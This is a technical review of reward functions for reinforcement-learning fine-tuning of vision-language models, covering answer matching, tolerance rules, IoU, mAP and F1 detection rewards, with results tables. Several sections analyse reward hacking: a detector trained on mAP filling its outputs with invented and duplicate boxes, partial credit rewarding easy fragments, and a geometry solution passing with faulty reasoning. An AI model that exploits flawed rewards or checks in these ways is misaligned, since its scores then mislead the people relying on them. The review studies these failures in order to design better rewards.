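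SWIFT's training on geometry was less stable. Rewards sometimes collapsed and did not recover, so the tutorial caps the size of each update. It also includes a solution in which the trained model reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning, which an answer check would accept. In the problem, a line AB touches a circle with center O at A, the line BO crosses the circle at C, and D is another point on the circle. Angle ABO is 32°, and the problem asks for angle ADC. The model correctly states that angle OAB is 90°, then assigns 58° to angle BAO, which is the same angle, and halves it to get 29°. The angle that measures 58° is AOB, and angle ADC is half of it, so 29° is correct.

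### Scoring an option letter

Many visual datasets consist of multiple-choice questions, where the gold label is a letter such as B. The checker uses a pattern to find the letter between the answer tags, whether it is written as "B", "(B)" or "B. 58°", and compares it with the label. A match earns 1 and anything else earns 0.

The main difficulty is extracting the answer letter. Without that step, "B. 58°" would not match "B". A pattern that takes the first standalone capital letter would wrongly extract A from "A cylinder is hidden, so B". The rule also compares only letters, so a model that works out the value in option B but then writes C gets no reward.

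Developers usually combine this rule with others. VLM-R1 lets users supply their own reward functions, although Shen and colleagues define only box rewards in their paper. *SFT or RL?* uses separate rules for digits, option letters, mathematical expressions and boxes, and a learned model to score open-ended answers. *Mixed-R1* (2025) sorts its training questions into five types, including yes-or-no and multiple-choice, and assigns four kinds of reward.

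These systems also reward format differently. *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives accuracy a weight of 0.9 and format 0.1, so a wrong answer in the proper tags earns a tenth of the maximum, compared with half under DeepSeek-R1's equal weights. *SFT or RL?* has no separate format reward but gives 0 whenever the checker can't extract an answer. The choice matters mainly early in training, because once every rollout in a group has the right tags, the format reward no longer affects the advantages. In a run without prior SFT, Tan and colleagues saw the model learn the format first, while its reasoning got shorter, and only then improve quickly in accuracy.

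Chen, Tu and colleagues measured each rule's contribution by training Qwen2.5-VL-3B with one rule removed at a time. Removing the rule for option letters lowered scores the most, but almost all of the drop was on one benchmark.

| Rule-based rewards in training | MathVision | MathVerse | WeMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 21.9 | 31.2 | 22.9 |
| All four rules | 22.2 | 34.9 | 30.1 |
| Without option letters | 21.5 | 33.9 | 18.4 |
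| Without mathematical expressions | 21.4 | 32.7 | 27.0 |
| Without digits | 23.5 | 34.6 | 28.8 |
| Without boxes | 22.8 | 35.3 | 30.0 |

WeMath consists of multiple-choice questions. A model trained only on questions answered with numbers, expressions and boxes may become less likely to answer with a letter, which would explain why it scored below the untrained model. The drop of nearly 12 points is therefore weak evidence that training on option letters improves mathematical ability.

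Multiple choice also rewards guessing. With four options, a group of eight pure guesses contains both right and wrong answers about 90% of the time, and GRPO then reinforces the lucky ones. *Beyond Multiple Choice* rewrites such questions in open form and reports that this yields a gain of about six percentage points on open questions.

Exact matching is still used, but larger projects have been replacing it with more flexible checkers. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) uses a language model with about 120 billion parameters to verify answers to general visual questions, and reports that this handles flawed gold labels better than string matching and makes training more stable. *Vero* (2026) uses different reward functions for different kinds of questions. Its baseline is a single program that parses numbers, symbolic expressions and option letters.

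### Three accuracy rules in *Reason-RFT*

Tan and colleagues designed a separate accuracy reward for each kind of answer in their data and added a format reward of 0 or 1. For counts and multiple-choice questions, they used exact match.

For numerical answers to geometry problems, they gave partial credit to near misses:

r = ½ [cos(π × (|a − g| − ε₁|g|) / ((ε₂ − ε₁)|g|)) + 1]

Here a is the model's answer and g is the gold label. An error smaller than ε₁ times the label earns the full reward of 1, and an error larger than ε₂ times the label earns 0. The formula gives the reward for errors between these thresholds. In the example, ε₁ is 5% and ε₂ is 20%.

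If the gold label is 50 and the model answers 55, the error is 5. Full credit ends at an error of 0.05 × 50 = 2.5, and all credit ends at 0.20 × 50 = 10. The error is (5 − 2.5)/(10 − 2.5) = 1/3 of the way between these thresholds, so the reward is (cos(π/3) + 1)/2 = 0.75. The cosine makes the reward fall slowly near both thresholds and fastest halfway between them.

| Answer (gold label 50) | 50 | 52 | 53 | 55 | 57 | 60 |
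|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tolerance rule | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0 |

If four rollouts answer 52, 55, 57 and 60, exact match gives the group no signal, while the tolerance rule ranks them. Tolerance is sensible for values read off a chart, where 52 may be as good a reading as 50. It makes less sense in geometry, where an angle of 50° has one correct value and a student who gets 52° has usually made a mistake, perhaps at the very beginning. Since 50 and 52 earn the same reward, the rule does not push the policy from 52 to 50. Tan and colleagues count a numerical test answer as correct only if it is mathematically equivalent to the label, so their training reward accepts answers that their test rejects. The formula also fails for a gold label of 0, because both thresholds and the denominator are then 0.

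Their remaining rule scores sequences. In the spatial transformation task, the model sees a scene before and after several changes and has to list the changes. Each step names a function (the kind of change), an object and a value, for example that the color of a certain cube becomes red. The reward is:

r = (n_full + α · n_partial + β · n_function) / max(predicted length, gold length)

n_full counts the steps that match completely, n_partial those with the right function and either the right object or the right value, and n_function those with only the right function. Suppose the gold sequence has four steps, and the model also lists four, of which two match completely, one has the wrong value and one has only the right function. With α and β at 0, the reward is 2/4 = 0.5. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, it is (2 + 0.5 + 0.25)/4 = 0.69.

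The denominator penalizes extra steps. A model that lists eight steps, including all four correct ones, gets 4/8 = 0.5. F1 would give the same answer 0.67, since its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1.

### Imitation, reinforcement learning, or both

Tan and colleagues compared four ways of training Qwen2-VL models of two sizes: SFT on answers alone, SFT on written reasoning followed by the answer, reinforcement learning (RL) without SFT, and RL after SFT on some of the written reasoning. The counting questions involve arithmetic, such as how many objects remain after someone removes the red ones. Each task has a test that resembles the training data and an out-of-domain test. The out-of-domain tests use SuperCLEVR for counting, a different problem collection for geometry, and scenes viewed from the side for transformations. The table gives results for the view from the left, and results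 from the right are similar.

| Model and test | Untrained | SFT on answers | SFT on reasoning | RL alone | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, counting | 82.4 | 96.2 | 85.5 | 98.4 | 96.8 |
| 2B, counting, out of domain | 32.0 | 39.2 | 46.5 | 44.8 | 51.2 |
| 2B, geometry | 25.9 | 51.3 | 43.1 | 47.7 | 49.0 |
| 2B, geometry, out of domain | 20.6 | 22.5 | 25.3 | 32.5 | 33.1 |
| 2B, transformations | 3.8 | 77.4 | 64.4 | 42.1 | 74.6 |
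| 2B, transformations, out of domain | 4.6 | 49.2 | 43.2 | 34.1 | 64.1 |
| 7B, counting | 98.6 | 95.0 | 87.3 | 99.4 | 95.6 |
| 7B, counting, out of domain | 42.1 | 33.9 | 42.4 | 53.0 | 51.0 |
| 7B, geometry | 43.3 | 51.3 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 59.3 |
| 7B, geometry, out of domain | 43.9 | 25.4 | 33.0 | 54.8 | 49.3 |
| 7B, transformations | 13.5 | 82.2 | 81.3 | 67.7 | 80.0 |
| 7B, transformations, out of domain | 12.7 | 54.3 | 47.9 | 57.2 | 59.4 |

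SFT scored highest on three of the six tests that resemble the training data: geometry for the small model and transformations for both. Each time, the winning version was trained on answers alone, the cheapest data to collect. Out of domain, the best score always came from a method that included RL. SFT sometimes lowered out-of-domain scores, most clearly in geometry, where training the 7B model on answers cut its score from 43.9 to 25.4.

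The R1-V team's own write-up reports the same pattern, with RL stronger out of domain and SFT sometimes stronger on familiar material. In *Rethinking RL Scaling for Vision Language Models*, Ma, Chern and colleagues (2025) also found that RL generalized better, even when the SFT data were high quality. But they complain that the field lacks standard evaluation protocols, which makes results from different groups hard to compare.

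On transformations, the small model did worse with RL alone than with either kind of SFT, even out of domain. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model had trouble adapting to answers written as functions. The model scored 3.8 before RL, so its early rollouts can't have contained many correct steps to reinforce.

The out-of-domain counting test shows a similar limit on questions that mix addition and subtraction, which the training questions never do. The untrained 2B model solved none of them. RL alone raised this to 5.2%, the same as SFT on answers, whereas SFT on written reasoning reached 36.8% and the combination 28.4%. This fits the finding by Yue and colleagues that RLVR mostly makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, although here the model also couldn't practice this type of question during training.

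*SFT or RL?* seems to contradict the case for combining the two methods. The instruction-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B averaged 32.5 on the six mathematics benchmarks after GRPO alone, but 19.8 after a round of SFT followed by GRPO. Chen, Tu and colleagues attribute the drop to the SFT examples, which they say taught the model to imitate the look of reasoning and so limited what it explored during RL. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning in those examples from text descriptions of the images, because it can't process images.

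An experiment in *Reason-RFT* helps reconcile the results. Tan and colleagues varied the examples used for SFT before RL and measured the 7B model's average score on the two geometry tests. The model scored 54.3 with geometry examples, 48.0 with a mixture from related tasks, and 41.4 with general visual puzzles and similar examples. The untrained model scored 43.6. So SFT before RL seems to help when its examples closely resemble the task and to hurt when they don't. Even with geometry examples, SFT followed by RL did no better on average than RL alone, which scored 54.9.

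### Does partial credit help?

*Reason-RFT* also tested whether the reward for transformations should give credit for partly correct steps. Tan and colleagues trained each model with no partial credit (α = β = 0), with partial credit (α = 0.5, β = 0.25) and with penalties (α = −0.25, β = −0.5). All the runs used SFT before RL.

| Model and treatment of partly right steps | Familiar view | View from the left | View from the right |
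|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, no credit | 74.6 | 64.1 | 64.1 |
| 2B, partial credit | 79.2 | 56.4 | 55.5 |
| 2B, penalty | 73.7 | 64.4 | 64.7 |
| 7B, no credit | 80.0 | 59.4 | 58.6 |
| 7B, partial credit | 80.9 | 53.2 | 52.6 |
| 7B, penalty | 75.0 | 64.8 | 63.2 |

Partial credit raised the 2B model's score by 4.6 points on the familiar view and lowered it by nearly 8 on the view from the left. The 7B model gained less than a point on the familiar view and lost about 6 from the left. Both models also did worse from the right, so the loss is unlikely to be an accident of one run. Tan and colleagues conclude that "soft rewards" may limit adaptability and that hard rewards are more effective for such tasks.

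Partial credit can change which response scores higher. Suppose again that the gold sequence has four steps. One response gets a single step completely right and the others completely wrong. Another gets the function and value right in every step but always names the wrong object, so it may be right that something turned red but wrong about which object did. Without partial credit, the first response scores 0.25 and the second scores 0. With partial credit, the first still scores 0.25 but the second scores 0.5, so GRPO reinforces the response that never identified the right object. A policy trained this way may learn to earn points for the easy parts of each step. This might explain the loss from the side, but that is a guess because the published scores don't separate errors about functions, objects and values.

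The gain on the familiar view may also be smaller than it looks. The test scores sequences step by step at several levels, so partial credit may make the training reward more like the test's scoring. Ranzato and colleagues similarly found in 2015 that training on one text metric raised that metric and little else.

The results with penalties are only weak support for strict rewards. For the 2B model, penalties changed every score by less than a point. For the 7B model, they raised scores by about 5 points on side views and lowered them by about 5 on the familiar view. The penalty rule is also flawed. A step with only the function right loses half a point, but a step with everything wrong loses nothing, so a model that is likely to get the object and value wrong scores better if it names the wrong function too. The better out-of-domain scores may have come from discouraging half-informed guesses,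 but a rule with this flaw is a poor basis for recommending strict rewards in general.

The experiment also did not test a binary reward, which would give 1 for a perfect sequence and 0 for everything else. Even with α and β at 0, a sequence with two correct steps out of four earns 0.5. A binary reward would probably have worked badly for the untrained 2B model, because every sequence in nearly all of its groups would have scored 0. The results do count against giving credit for fragments of a step, which a model can earn without working out what changed. Credit for complete steps is different, because a model that gets more of them right is closer to solving the whole problem.

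## Overlap rewards for locating objects (from March 2025)

### One object, one box

Exact match suits counts and option letters but not bounding boxes. A box is four pixel coordinates, and two people who draw one around the same dog will rarely agree on all four, so a model would almost never earn an exact-match reward. IoU instead measures how much the model's box and the gold box overlap. Unlike the partial credit in *Reason-RFT*, a high IoU means the answer is nearly right as a whole.

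The simplest use is referring expression comprehension, in which the model draws a box around the one object in an image that a phrase describes. Shen and colleagues rewarded the model with the IoU between its box and the gold box, plus a format reward of 0 or 1. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B for 600 steps on the standard datasets RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg, whose phrases say where an object is or what it looks like. They also tested the model on LISA-Grounding, where it has to work out which object the phrase refers to, for instance by recognizing which soccer player is the goalkeeper.

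| Accuracy | Untrained | SFT | RL with IoU reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | 88.7 | 88.7 | 90.6 |
| RefCOCO+ | 82.0 | 82.3 | 84.3 |
| RefCOCOg | 86.1 | 86.0 | 87.1 |
| LISA-Grounding | 56.5 | 54.8 | 63.1 |

The model gained only one to two points on the familiar datasets but 6.6 on LISA-Grounding. It gained 5.3 of those 6.6 points in the first 100 steps, when its RefCOCO score had not changed, so tighter boxes are unlikely to be the main cause. The model may have learned early to use the reasoning that the prompt asks for, or simply to answer in the required format.

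Raw IoU has a weakness in combination with GRPO, which can strongly reinforce a terrible box just because the rest of its group is worse. Köksal and Alatan (2025), in *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards*, use a quantized reward that avoids this:

r = 1 if IoU ≥ 0.7, r = IoU if 0.4 ≤ IoU < 0.7, and r = 0 if IoU < 0.4.

Four boxes with IoUs of 0.08, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02 now all get a reward of 0, so the group gives no signal. A group of four boxes with IoUs between 0.75 and 0.95 gives no signal either, because all four get 1. This is sensible if the differences between them are no larger than the annotator's imprecision. The rule also makes the reward jump from 0.69 to 1 when the IoU rises from 0.69 to 0.70.

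The drawback is a lack of signal when the model is still bad at the task. Köksal and Alatan trained Qwen2-VL-2B, which started with only 9.5% of its boxes reaching an IoU of 0.5 on a satellite benchmark. They sampled just four rollouts per question, so many of the early groups probably received no reward. Even so, the score rose to 61.8% after training on 2,000 images, 843 of them for locating objects. It reached 51.7% with 128 images and 35.4% with two, but fell to 8.5% with one. The results for tiny training sets are noisy, because Köksal and Alatan picked the examples at random and reported each run at its best checkpoint. Their evidence for quantizing the reward comes from an earlier project, TinyRS, in which they found that it gave more stable and balanced results.

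### *Visual-RFT*: many objects, few images

Images often contain several objects of the same kind. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Visual-RFT*, prompt the model with a category, such as "dog", and ask for a box around every instance, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. The checker sorts the boxes by confidence and pairs them with gold boxes. A box with no partner, or with an IoU below a threshold, gets an IoU of 0. The reward has three parts:

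r = mean IoU of the predicted boxes + mean confidence score + format reward

A box with confidence c gets a confidence score of c if it has a match and 1 − c if it doesn't. Suppose a model predicts three boxes with IoUs of 0.8, 0.6 and 0 and confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. The mean IoU is 1.4/3 = 0.47, and the mean confidence score is (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.6)/3 = 0.73. A correct format adds 1, which brings the total to 2.20.

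The confidence score penalizes the model for being sure of a wrong box, but it doesn't train the model to report how likely a box is to match. If a box has a probability p of matching, stating c earns pc + (1 − p)(1 − c) on average. This is highest at c = 1 when p is above one half and at c = 0 when p is below it, so a model that maximizes the score would never state 0.7. This is a drawback for a system that will be evaluated on mAP, which depends on ranking the boxes by confidence.

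For classification, the reward is 1 for the right class and 0 otherwise, plus the format reward. Liu and colleagues tested it on four datasets of flowers, pets, aircraft and cars, with 1 to 16 training images per class. With one image per class, training with this reward raised Qwen2-VL-2B's average accuracy from 56.0% to 80.3%, while SFT on the same images lowered it to 51.7%.

Much of this gap comes from the 196 car models, where SFT cut accuracy from 56.8% to 30.0% and RL raised it to 93.8%. The last two columns below exclude the cars.

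| Images per class | SFT, all four datasets | RL, all four | SFT, without cars | RL, without cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (untrained) | 56.0 | 56.0 | 55.7 | 55.7 |
| 1 | 51.7 | 80.3 | 58.9 | 75.8 |
| 4 | 55.6 | 81.9 | 60.6 | 77.4 |
| 16 | 64.0 | 85.3 | 71.5 | 81.9 |

RL still wins clearly, but its lead is 17 points instead of 29 with one image per class, and 10 instead of 21 with 16. Oddly, SFT did worse on cars than no training at all, even with 16 images of each, although it trains the model to write the same names used in the test. The SFT baseline may have been badly tuned for that dataset. One photograph per class is hardly enough to teach a model to tell 196 cars apart, so the more likely explanation for the 93.8% is that Qwen2-VL could already recognize most of them. RL would then have trained it to give their names reliably and in the dataset's form, much as Yue and colleagues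 found for mathematics.

The advantage of RL is more even in detection. LVIS is a dataset with many rare categories, and the last two rows use drawings of anime monsters, which look very different from the photographs in the other tests.

| Few-shot detection, mAP | Untrained | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, eight COCO classes, 1 image each | 19.6 | 19.5 | 33.6 |
| 2B, eight COCO classes, 2 images each | 19.6 | 21.0 | 41.5 |
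| 2B, eight COCO classes, 16 images each | 19.6 | 31.3 | 46.8 |
| 7B, eight COCO classes, 4 images each | 43.0 | 44.1 | 54.3 |
| 2B, six rare LVIS classes | 4.0 | 10.0 | 19.4 |
| 7B, six rare LVIS classes | 15.4 | 27.6 | 33.8 |
| 2B, anime monsters, 4 images each | 20.6 | 26.8 | 61.8 |
| 2B, anime monsters, 16 images each | 20.6 | 51.3 | 63.4 |

On the anime drawings, SFT trailed RL by 35 points with four images per class but by only 12 with 16, so part of RL's advantage is that it needs fewer examples to improve. On COCO and LVIS, both methods ran for 200 steps, but RL used more compute per step because the model writes several complete answers to every question, whereas in SFT it only processes a given one.

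### What *Visual-RFT++* changed

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) published an extended version, *Visual-RFT++*, in November 2026. They kept the box and classification rewards and most of the results, but redid one experiment, on detecting classes absent from the training data. In the original, they trained on 65 COCO classes and tested on 15 others. The 2B model's mAP on the unseen classes rose from 9.8 to 13.6 with SFT and to 31.3 with RL. In the new version, they trained on ten images from each of 48 classes and tested on 17 others, and the score rose from 9.6 to 16.7 with SFT and to 27.9 with RL. RL's lead over SFT shrank from 17.7 points to 11.2 for the 2B model, and from 10.1 to 5.4 for the 7B model.

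They also tested the reward's settings, using eight images per class for the eight COCO categories. An IoU threshold of 0.5 gave an mAP of 47.4, compared with 45.1 at 0.3 and 43.6 at 0.7. A low threshold lets poor boxes count as matches, and a high one leaves few matches to learn from. Halving the weight of the IoU reward lowered the score to 44.0, compared with 45.0 for the confidence reward and 45.7 for the format reward. The format reward should hardly matter once the model has learned the format, so its drop of 1.7 points may be ordinary variation between runs. If so, the drops of two or three points don't mean much either.

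The larger change is that *Visual-RFT++* trains models to use tools. In one task the model searches the web to answer questions about an image, and in another it writes code to rotate, crop or brighten a damaged image before answering. The checker grades the short final answer by its F1 word overlap with the gold answer. The model also earns a reward for each tool call, so it is graded partly on intermediate steps. The reward for a search query is its similarity in meaning to a gold query, as measured by a neural network, and the reward for any block of code is 1, regardless of what the code does.

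F1 worked better as a training reward than exact match, even when the test was scored by exact match. Over three runs each, Liu and colleagues measured an exact-match score of 55.3% on the search test after training on F1 and 48.0% after training on exact match. In the coding task the scores were 35.0% and 32.0%. The untrained model's F1 on the coding test was 32.1. Training with the permissive code reward raised it to 50.7, while rewarding similarity to a reference program lowered it to 28.4. Many different programs can straighten a picture, so rewarding similarity to one of them penalizes other correct solutions.

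### How a detector learned to list everything

*Visual-RFT* prompts the model for one category at a time. Shen and colleagues set a harder task, open-vocabulary detection, in which the prompt lists several descriptions and the model returns a labeled box for every matching object. To teach the model to say when something is absent, they added one to three descriptions from other images to each prompt. The model got worse when they used mAP, the obvious choice, as the reward.

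The cause was a detail of the official COCO evaluation code, which skips any category that has no gold box in the images being evaluated. This makes little difference on a whole dataset, because every category appears somewhere, but a training reward scores one image at a time. Suppose an image shows a dog, and the prompt asks for a dog, a cat and an umbrella. A model that draws one good box around the dog gets an mAP of 1, and it still gets 1 if it also draws boxes for a nonexistent cat and umbrella, because the code ignores those boxes.

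Adding a box for a doubtful object can therefore raise the reward if the object is there, and doesn't lower it if it isn't. Within a group, rollouts that list more categories sometimes score higher for it and never lower, so GRPO reinforces them. Average precision can also leave repeated boxes unpenalized, since a false box ranked below the last correct one doesn't change the precision at any level of recall already reached. The outputs grew steadily longer, most of all in runs without the KL term, and filled up with invented objects and exact copies of earlier boxes.

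The COCO test prompt always names all 80 categories, and the evaluation covers the whole dataset, so if the model reports a cat in an image without one, that counts as a false detection.

| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-3B | COCO mAP | Precision | Recall | OVDEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 | 56.1 | 33.8 | 25.5 |
| SFT | 18.5 | 53.2 | 39.4 | 26.5 |
| RL, average precision at IoU 0.5 | 11.4 | 45.3 | 31.9 | 21.5 |
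| RL, mAP | 11.8 | 46.0 | 33.3 | 21.7 |
| RL, mAP with surplus penalty | 21.1 | 67.3 | 43.8 | 31.0 |

Recall barely changed with plain mAP as the reward, going from 33.8 to 33.3, so the extra boxes did not find more objects. Training on the benchmark's own metric lowered the benchmark score, which is a clear case of reward hacking.

Shen and colleagues repaired the reward with one factor:

r = min(1, number of gold boxes / number of predicted boxes) × mAP

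In the example, the correct answer still earns 1, and the answer with three boxes earns 1/3. The repaired reward raised COCO mAP to 21.1. Pinto and colleagues had penalized duplicate boxes for a similar reason in 2023. But the penalty needs complete gold labels. If an annotator overlooked a second dog, a model that boxes both dogs gets half the reward. Shen and colleagues chose their training set, the Description Detection Dataset, partly because its annotations are complete.

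The training data mattered as much as the penalty. After training on COCO's own images, the model scored 12.6 on the COCO test, lower than before training. Shen and colleagues suspect one-word labels such as "person" and "car" are too simple to encourage reasoning, whereas the Description Detection Dataset uses full sentences. They didn't isolate this from the other differences between the datasets.

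OVDEval, the second benchmark in the table, breaks detection down by the kind of knowledge it requires. Both methods lowered the untrained model's score for understanding positions, from 47.9 to 42.9 with RL and 33.7 with SFT, so the 9.2-point lead over SFT that the paper highlights reflects a smaller decline. RL's largest gains over the untrained model were in recognizing celebrities, from 13.2 to 55.0, and landmarks, from 21.3 to 47.9, but SFT achieved nearly the same scores in both. The clearest gain specific to RL was in relationships between objects, where it raised the score from 13.1 to 21.5 while SFT left it unchanged.

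### Four dogs

A detection reward needs penalties for both surplus boxes and missed objects, but several published rewards lack a penalty for missed objects.

Suppose a model is asked to locate every dog in an image that contains four. Output A has one box with an IoU of 0.95, and output B has four boxes, one per dog, each with an IoU of 0.80. B is the better answer, but the mean IoU over predicted boxes, as in *Visual-RFT*, is 0.95 for A and 0.80 for B, so GRPO would reinforce A, which misses three dogs. If the model is equally confident in all its boxes, the confidence score doesn't change the order.

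F1 puts B first. With a minimum IoU of 0.5, A has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/4, for an F1 of 0.40, while B scores 1. But F1 with a fixed threshold ignores how well the boxes fit, so four boxes at 0.55 would earn as much as four at 0.80. Park, Kim and Ro (2026), in *TARS*, a paper from November 2026 on recognizing rare species, combine fit and number in one rule:

r = total IoU of the matched boxes / max(number of predicted boxes, number of gold boxes)

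A earns 0.95/4 = 0.24 and B earns 3.2/4 = 0.80. *Reason-RFT* used the same denominator for its sequences of changes.

A reward can also leave both kinds of error unpenalized. *Boosting the Generalization and Reasoning of Vision Language Models* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2025) averages the IoU over valid matches only and gives a reward of 1 if this average is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The table adds output C, which has B's four boxes followed by four that contain no object.

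| Rule | Used by | A: one box | B: four boxes | C: four good, four false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean IoU over predicted boxes | Liu and colleagues | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Mean IoU over matches, pass above 0.5 | Deng and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| mAP with surplus penalty | Shen and colleagues | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Total IoU over the larger count | Park and colleagues | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
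| F1 at IoU 0.5 | – | 0.40 | 1 | 0.67 |

The mAP figures use COCO's ten IoU thresholds. B's boxes pass seven of them, so B scores 0.70. A passes all ten but finds only a quarter of the dogs.

Whether a flawed rule does harm depends on the data. Deng and colleagues took their detection images from RefCOCO, where each phrase describes one object, so the model had few objects to miss. The eight COCO classes in *Visual-RFT* include toilets, beds, stop signs and fire hydrants, which often appear alone. With one gold box, the mean over predicted boxes gives the same reward as the rule in *TARS* if the model outputs at least one box. The fault should appear in crowded scenes, and a test on the full COCO dataset supports this.

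### Matching and counting in *Perception-R1*

*Perception-R1* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives each visual task its own reward. The reward for locating one described object is IoU. For counting, the model marks each object with a point and counts the points, and the reward depends on the distance from each point to its gold point. For reading a page of text, the reward uses edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the output into the gold text. The detection reward combines IoU for location, F1 for the number of objects, and a reward for the right class with a penalty for missed objects. The right format adds 1 to the reward, and a wrong one subtracts 1.

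With several objects, the checker must first match predictions to gold objects. Matching them in listed order fails easily. If the gold list starts with the left dog and the model starts with the right one, two perfect boxes can both get an IoU of 0. A greedy rule, which always takes the best remaining pair, handles this case but can go wrong when objects overlap. Suppose box 1 has an IoU of 0.60 with dog X and 0.50 with dog Y, and box 2 has 0.55 with X and 0 with Y. The greedy rule pairs box 1 with X and leaves box 2 with Y, for a total of 0.60. Pairing box 1 with Y and box 2 with X gives 1.05. Yu and colleagues use the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method that always finds the pairing with the highest total.

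Replacing this with pairing in the listed order lowered the COCO detection score from 31.9 to 23.5. Yu and colleagues also call the loss in counting substantial, but in their table it is 1.0 point on one set of images (78.1 to 77.1) and 0.2 on another. Perhaps the model learned to list its points in the same order as the gold labels, which would make matching unnecessary.

They also added the detection rewards one at a time, training Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 10,000 COCO images. AP here means the same as mAP.

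| Rewards, besides format | AP | AP at IoU 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 16.1 | 23.7 |
| IoU | 18.8 | 25.3 |
| IoU and class | 20.2 | 27.3 |
| IoU, class and F1 | 27.6 | 42.0 |
| IoU, class, F1 and missed-object penalty | 28.1 | 42.0 |

The F1 reward adds 7.4 points of AP and nearly 15 at the looser threshold, which is most of the improvement, as expected from the four-dog example. Yu and colleagues average their IoU reward over the predicted boxes, so before they added F1, nothing in the reward counted the dogs the model missed. The evidence is indirect because the table doesn't give recall. They also added the rewards in only one order, so the effect of F1 without the class reward is unknown. The penalty for missed objects added only half a point, probably because F1 already covered most of what the penalty measures.

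The final detection model, which moved on to harder images and more rollouts during training, reached the 31.9. Yu and colleagues call it the first general vision-language model to pass 30 on this benchmark and say that it matches or exceeds specialized systems. Of the three specialized systems in their table, it beats YOLOv3 (27.9) but not Faster R-CNN (35.6) or DETR (42.0). The overlap reward doubled the general model's score but left it far below the 54.3 that Pinto and colleagues had reached on COCO in 2023 by training a dedicated detector on a reward of the same family.

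A comparison with SFT suggests where such rewards are worth using. The tasks in the counting and detection columns involve many objects per image, while those in the other two columns don't involve matching.

| Training | RefCOCO | Reading text (F1) | Counting | COCO detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8 | 94.4 | 60.2 | 16.1 |
| SFT | 88.2 | 95.3 | 58.0 | 25.9 |
| RL | 89.1 | 95.7 | 78.1 | 31.9 |
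| SFT, then RL | 88.4 | 97.3 | 77.1 | 30.8 |

RL beat SFT by less than a point on RefCOCO and on reading, by 6 points on detection and by 20 on counting. SFT is at a particular disadvantage with lists because it trains the model to reproduce the gold objects in one order, and a correct list in another order counts as a mistake at almost every token. A matching reward accepts any order. Yu and colleagues offer the more general explanation that harder visual tasks leave RL more room to explore.

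### Rare classes

Even with a reward that scores every image sensibly, a model can fail to improve on part of the task, because training adds up the updates from all images. Park and colleagues studied this with small, imbalanced datasets of squirrels, damselflies, birds and crop pests. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with SFT and then with GRPO, using exact match on the species name as the reward for classification and their set-size rule for detection. On the squirrels, ordinary GRPO raised overall accuracy from 57.4% to 59.3%, but accuracy on species with fewer than 20 training images fell from 42.9% to 42.1%. GRPO compares rollouts for the same image, so the advantage doesn't depend on how often a species appears.

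Their remedy multiplies the advantages by a weight for each class. They divide the average number of images per class by the number for this class, then multiply by the SFT model's error rate on it. They raise the result to a power (0.75 for classification, 1 for detection) and divide it by the median of these values across all classes. Any weight below 1 is set to 1. For example, suppose the power is 1, the average class has 50 images, and the median is 0.5. A pest with 10 images and a 60% error rate gets 5 × 0.6 = 3, so its advantages are multiplied by 3 / 0.5 = 6. A pest with 100 images and a 20% error rate gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which is below the median, so its advantages don't change.

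On the squirrels, this raised accuracy to 48.4% for rare species and 62.7% overall, averaged over three runs. Showing rare species more often during GRPO gave higher accuracy on them (52.4%) and nearly the same accuracy overall (62.0%). In crop pest detection, F1 for rare classes was 23.8 after SFT, 23.5 after ordinary GRPO and 27.7 after GRPO with the weights. The weights can't help when the model never gets a rare species right, because the advantage is then 0 and multiplying it by a weight still gives 0.

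### Does written reasoning help a model see?

Most of these systems copied DeepSeek-R1's prompt along with its algorithm, so the model writes out its reasoning before it gives a box. Reasoning has an obvious use in solving an algebra problem, but it is less clear what a model should write before locating a dog in an image.

Liu and colleagues claim in *Visual-RFT* that the thinking process significantly improves both classification and the location of objects. They support this with example images and the model's reasoning, but do not compare the model with one trained to answer directly. Shen and colleagues take a similar view. After they added the surplus penalty, their detector began to identify which of the requested objects were present before drawing any boxes, which they call an "OD (object detection) aha moment". This step is sensible and may well have helped, but they also report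 no run without reasoning, and the penalty alone might explain the gain.

Yu and colleagues compared models trained with and without written reasoning, testing each in the way they had trained it.

| Task | Untrained | RL with reasoning | RL without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | 86.8 | 75.1 | 89.1 |
| RefCOCO+ | 77.1 | 67.9 | 81.7 |
| RefCOCOg | 83.3 | 71.3 | 85.7 |
| Reading text (F1) | 94.4 | 77.3 | 95.7 |
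| Counting | 60.2 | 74.9 | 78.1 |
| COCO detection | 16.1 | 25.7 | 28.1 |

Reasoning lowered the score on every task. On RefCOCO, the model that reasoned scored 14 points below the one that didn't, and nearly 12 below the untrained model. The harm was much smaller in counting and detection, where the model that reasoned still scored well above the untrained model. Yu and colleagues argue that locating an object takes a single step of looking, and that reasoning in words does little to help.

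The size of the drop may be specific to the model. They used Qwen2-VL-2B for everything except detection, the same small model as in *R1-V*, where forced reasoning may also have hurt performance. Shen and colleagues trained the newer Qwen2.5-VL-3B to reason on the same RefCOCO data, and its accuracy rose from 88.7 to 90.6. So reasoning doesn't always lower accuracy on this task, though the newer model might have done as well or better without it.

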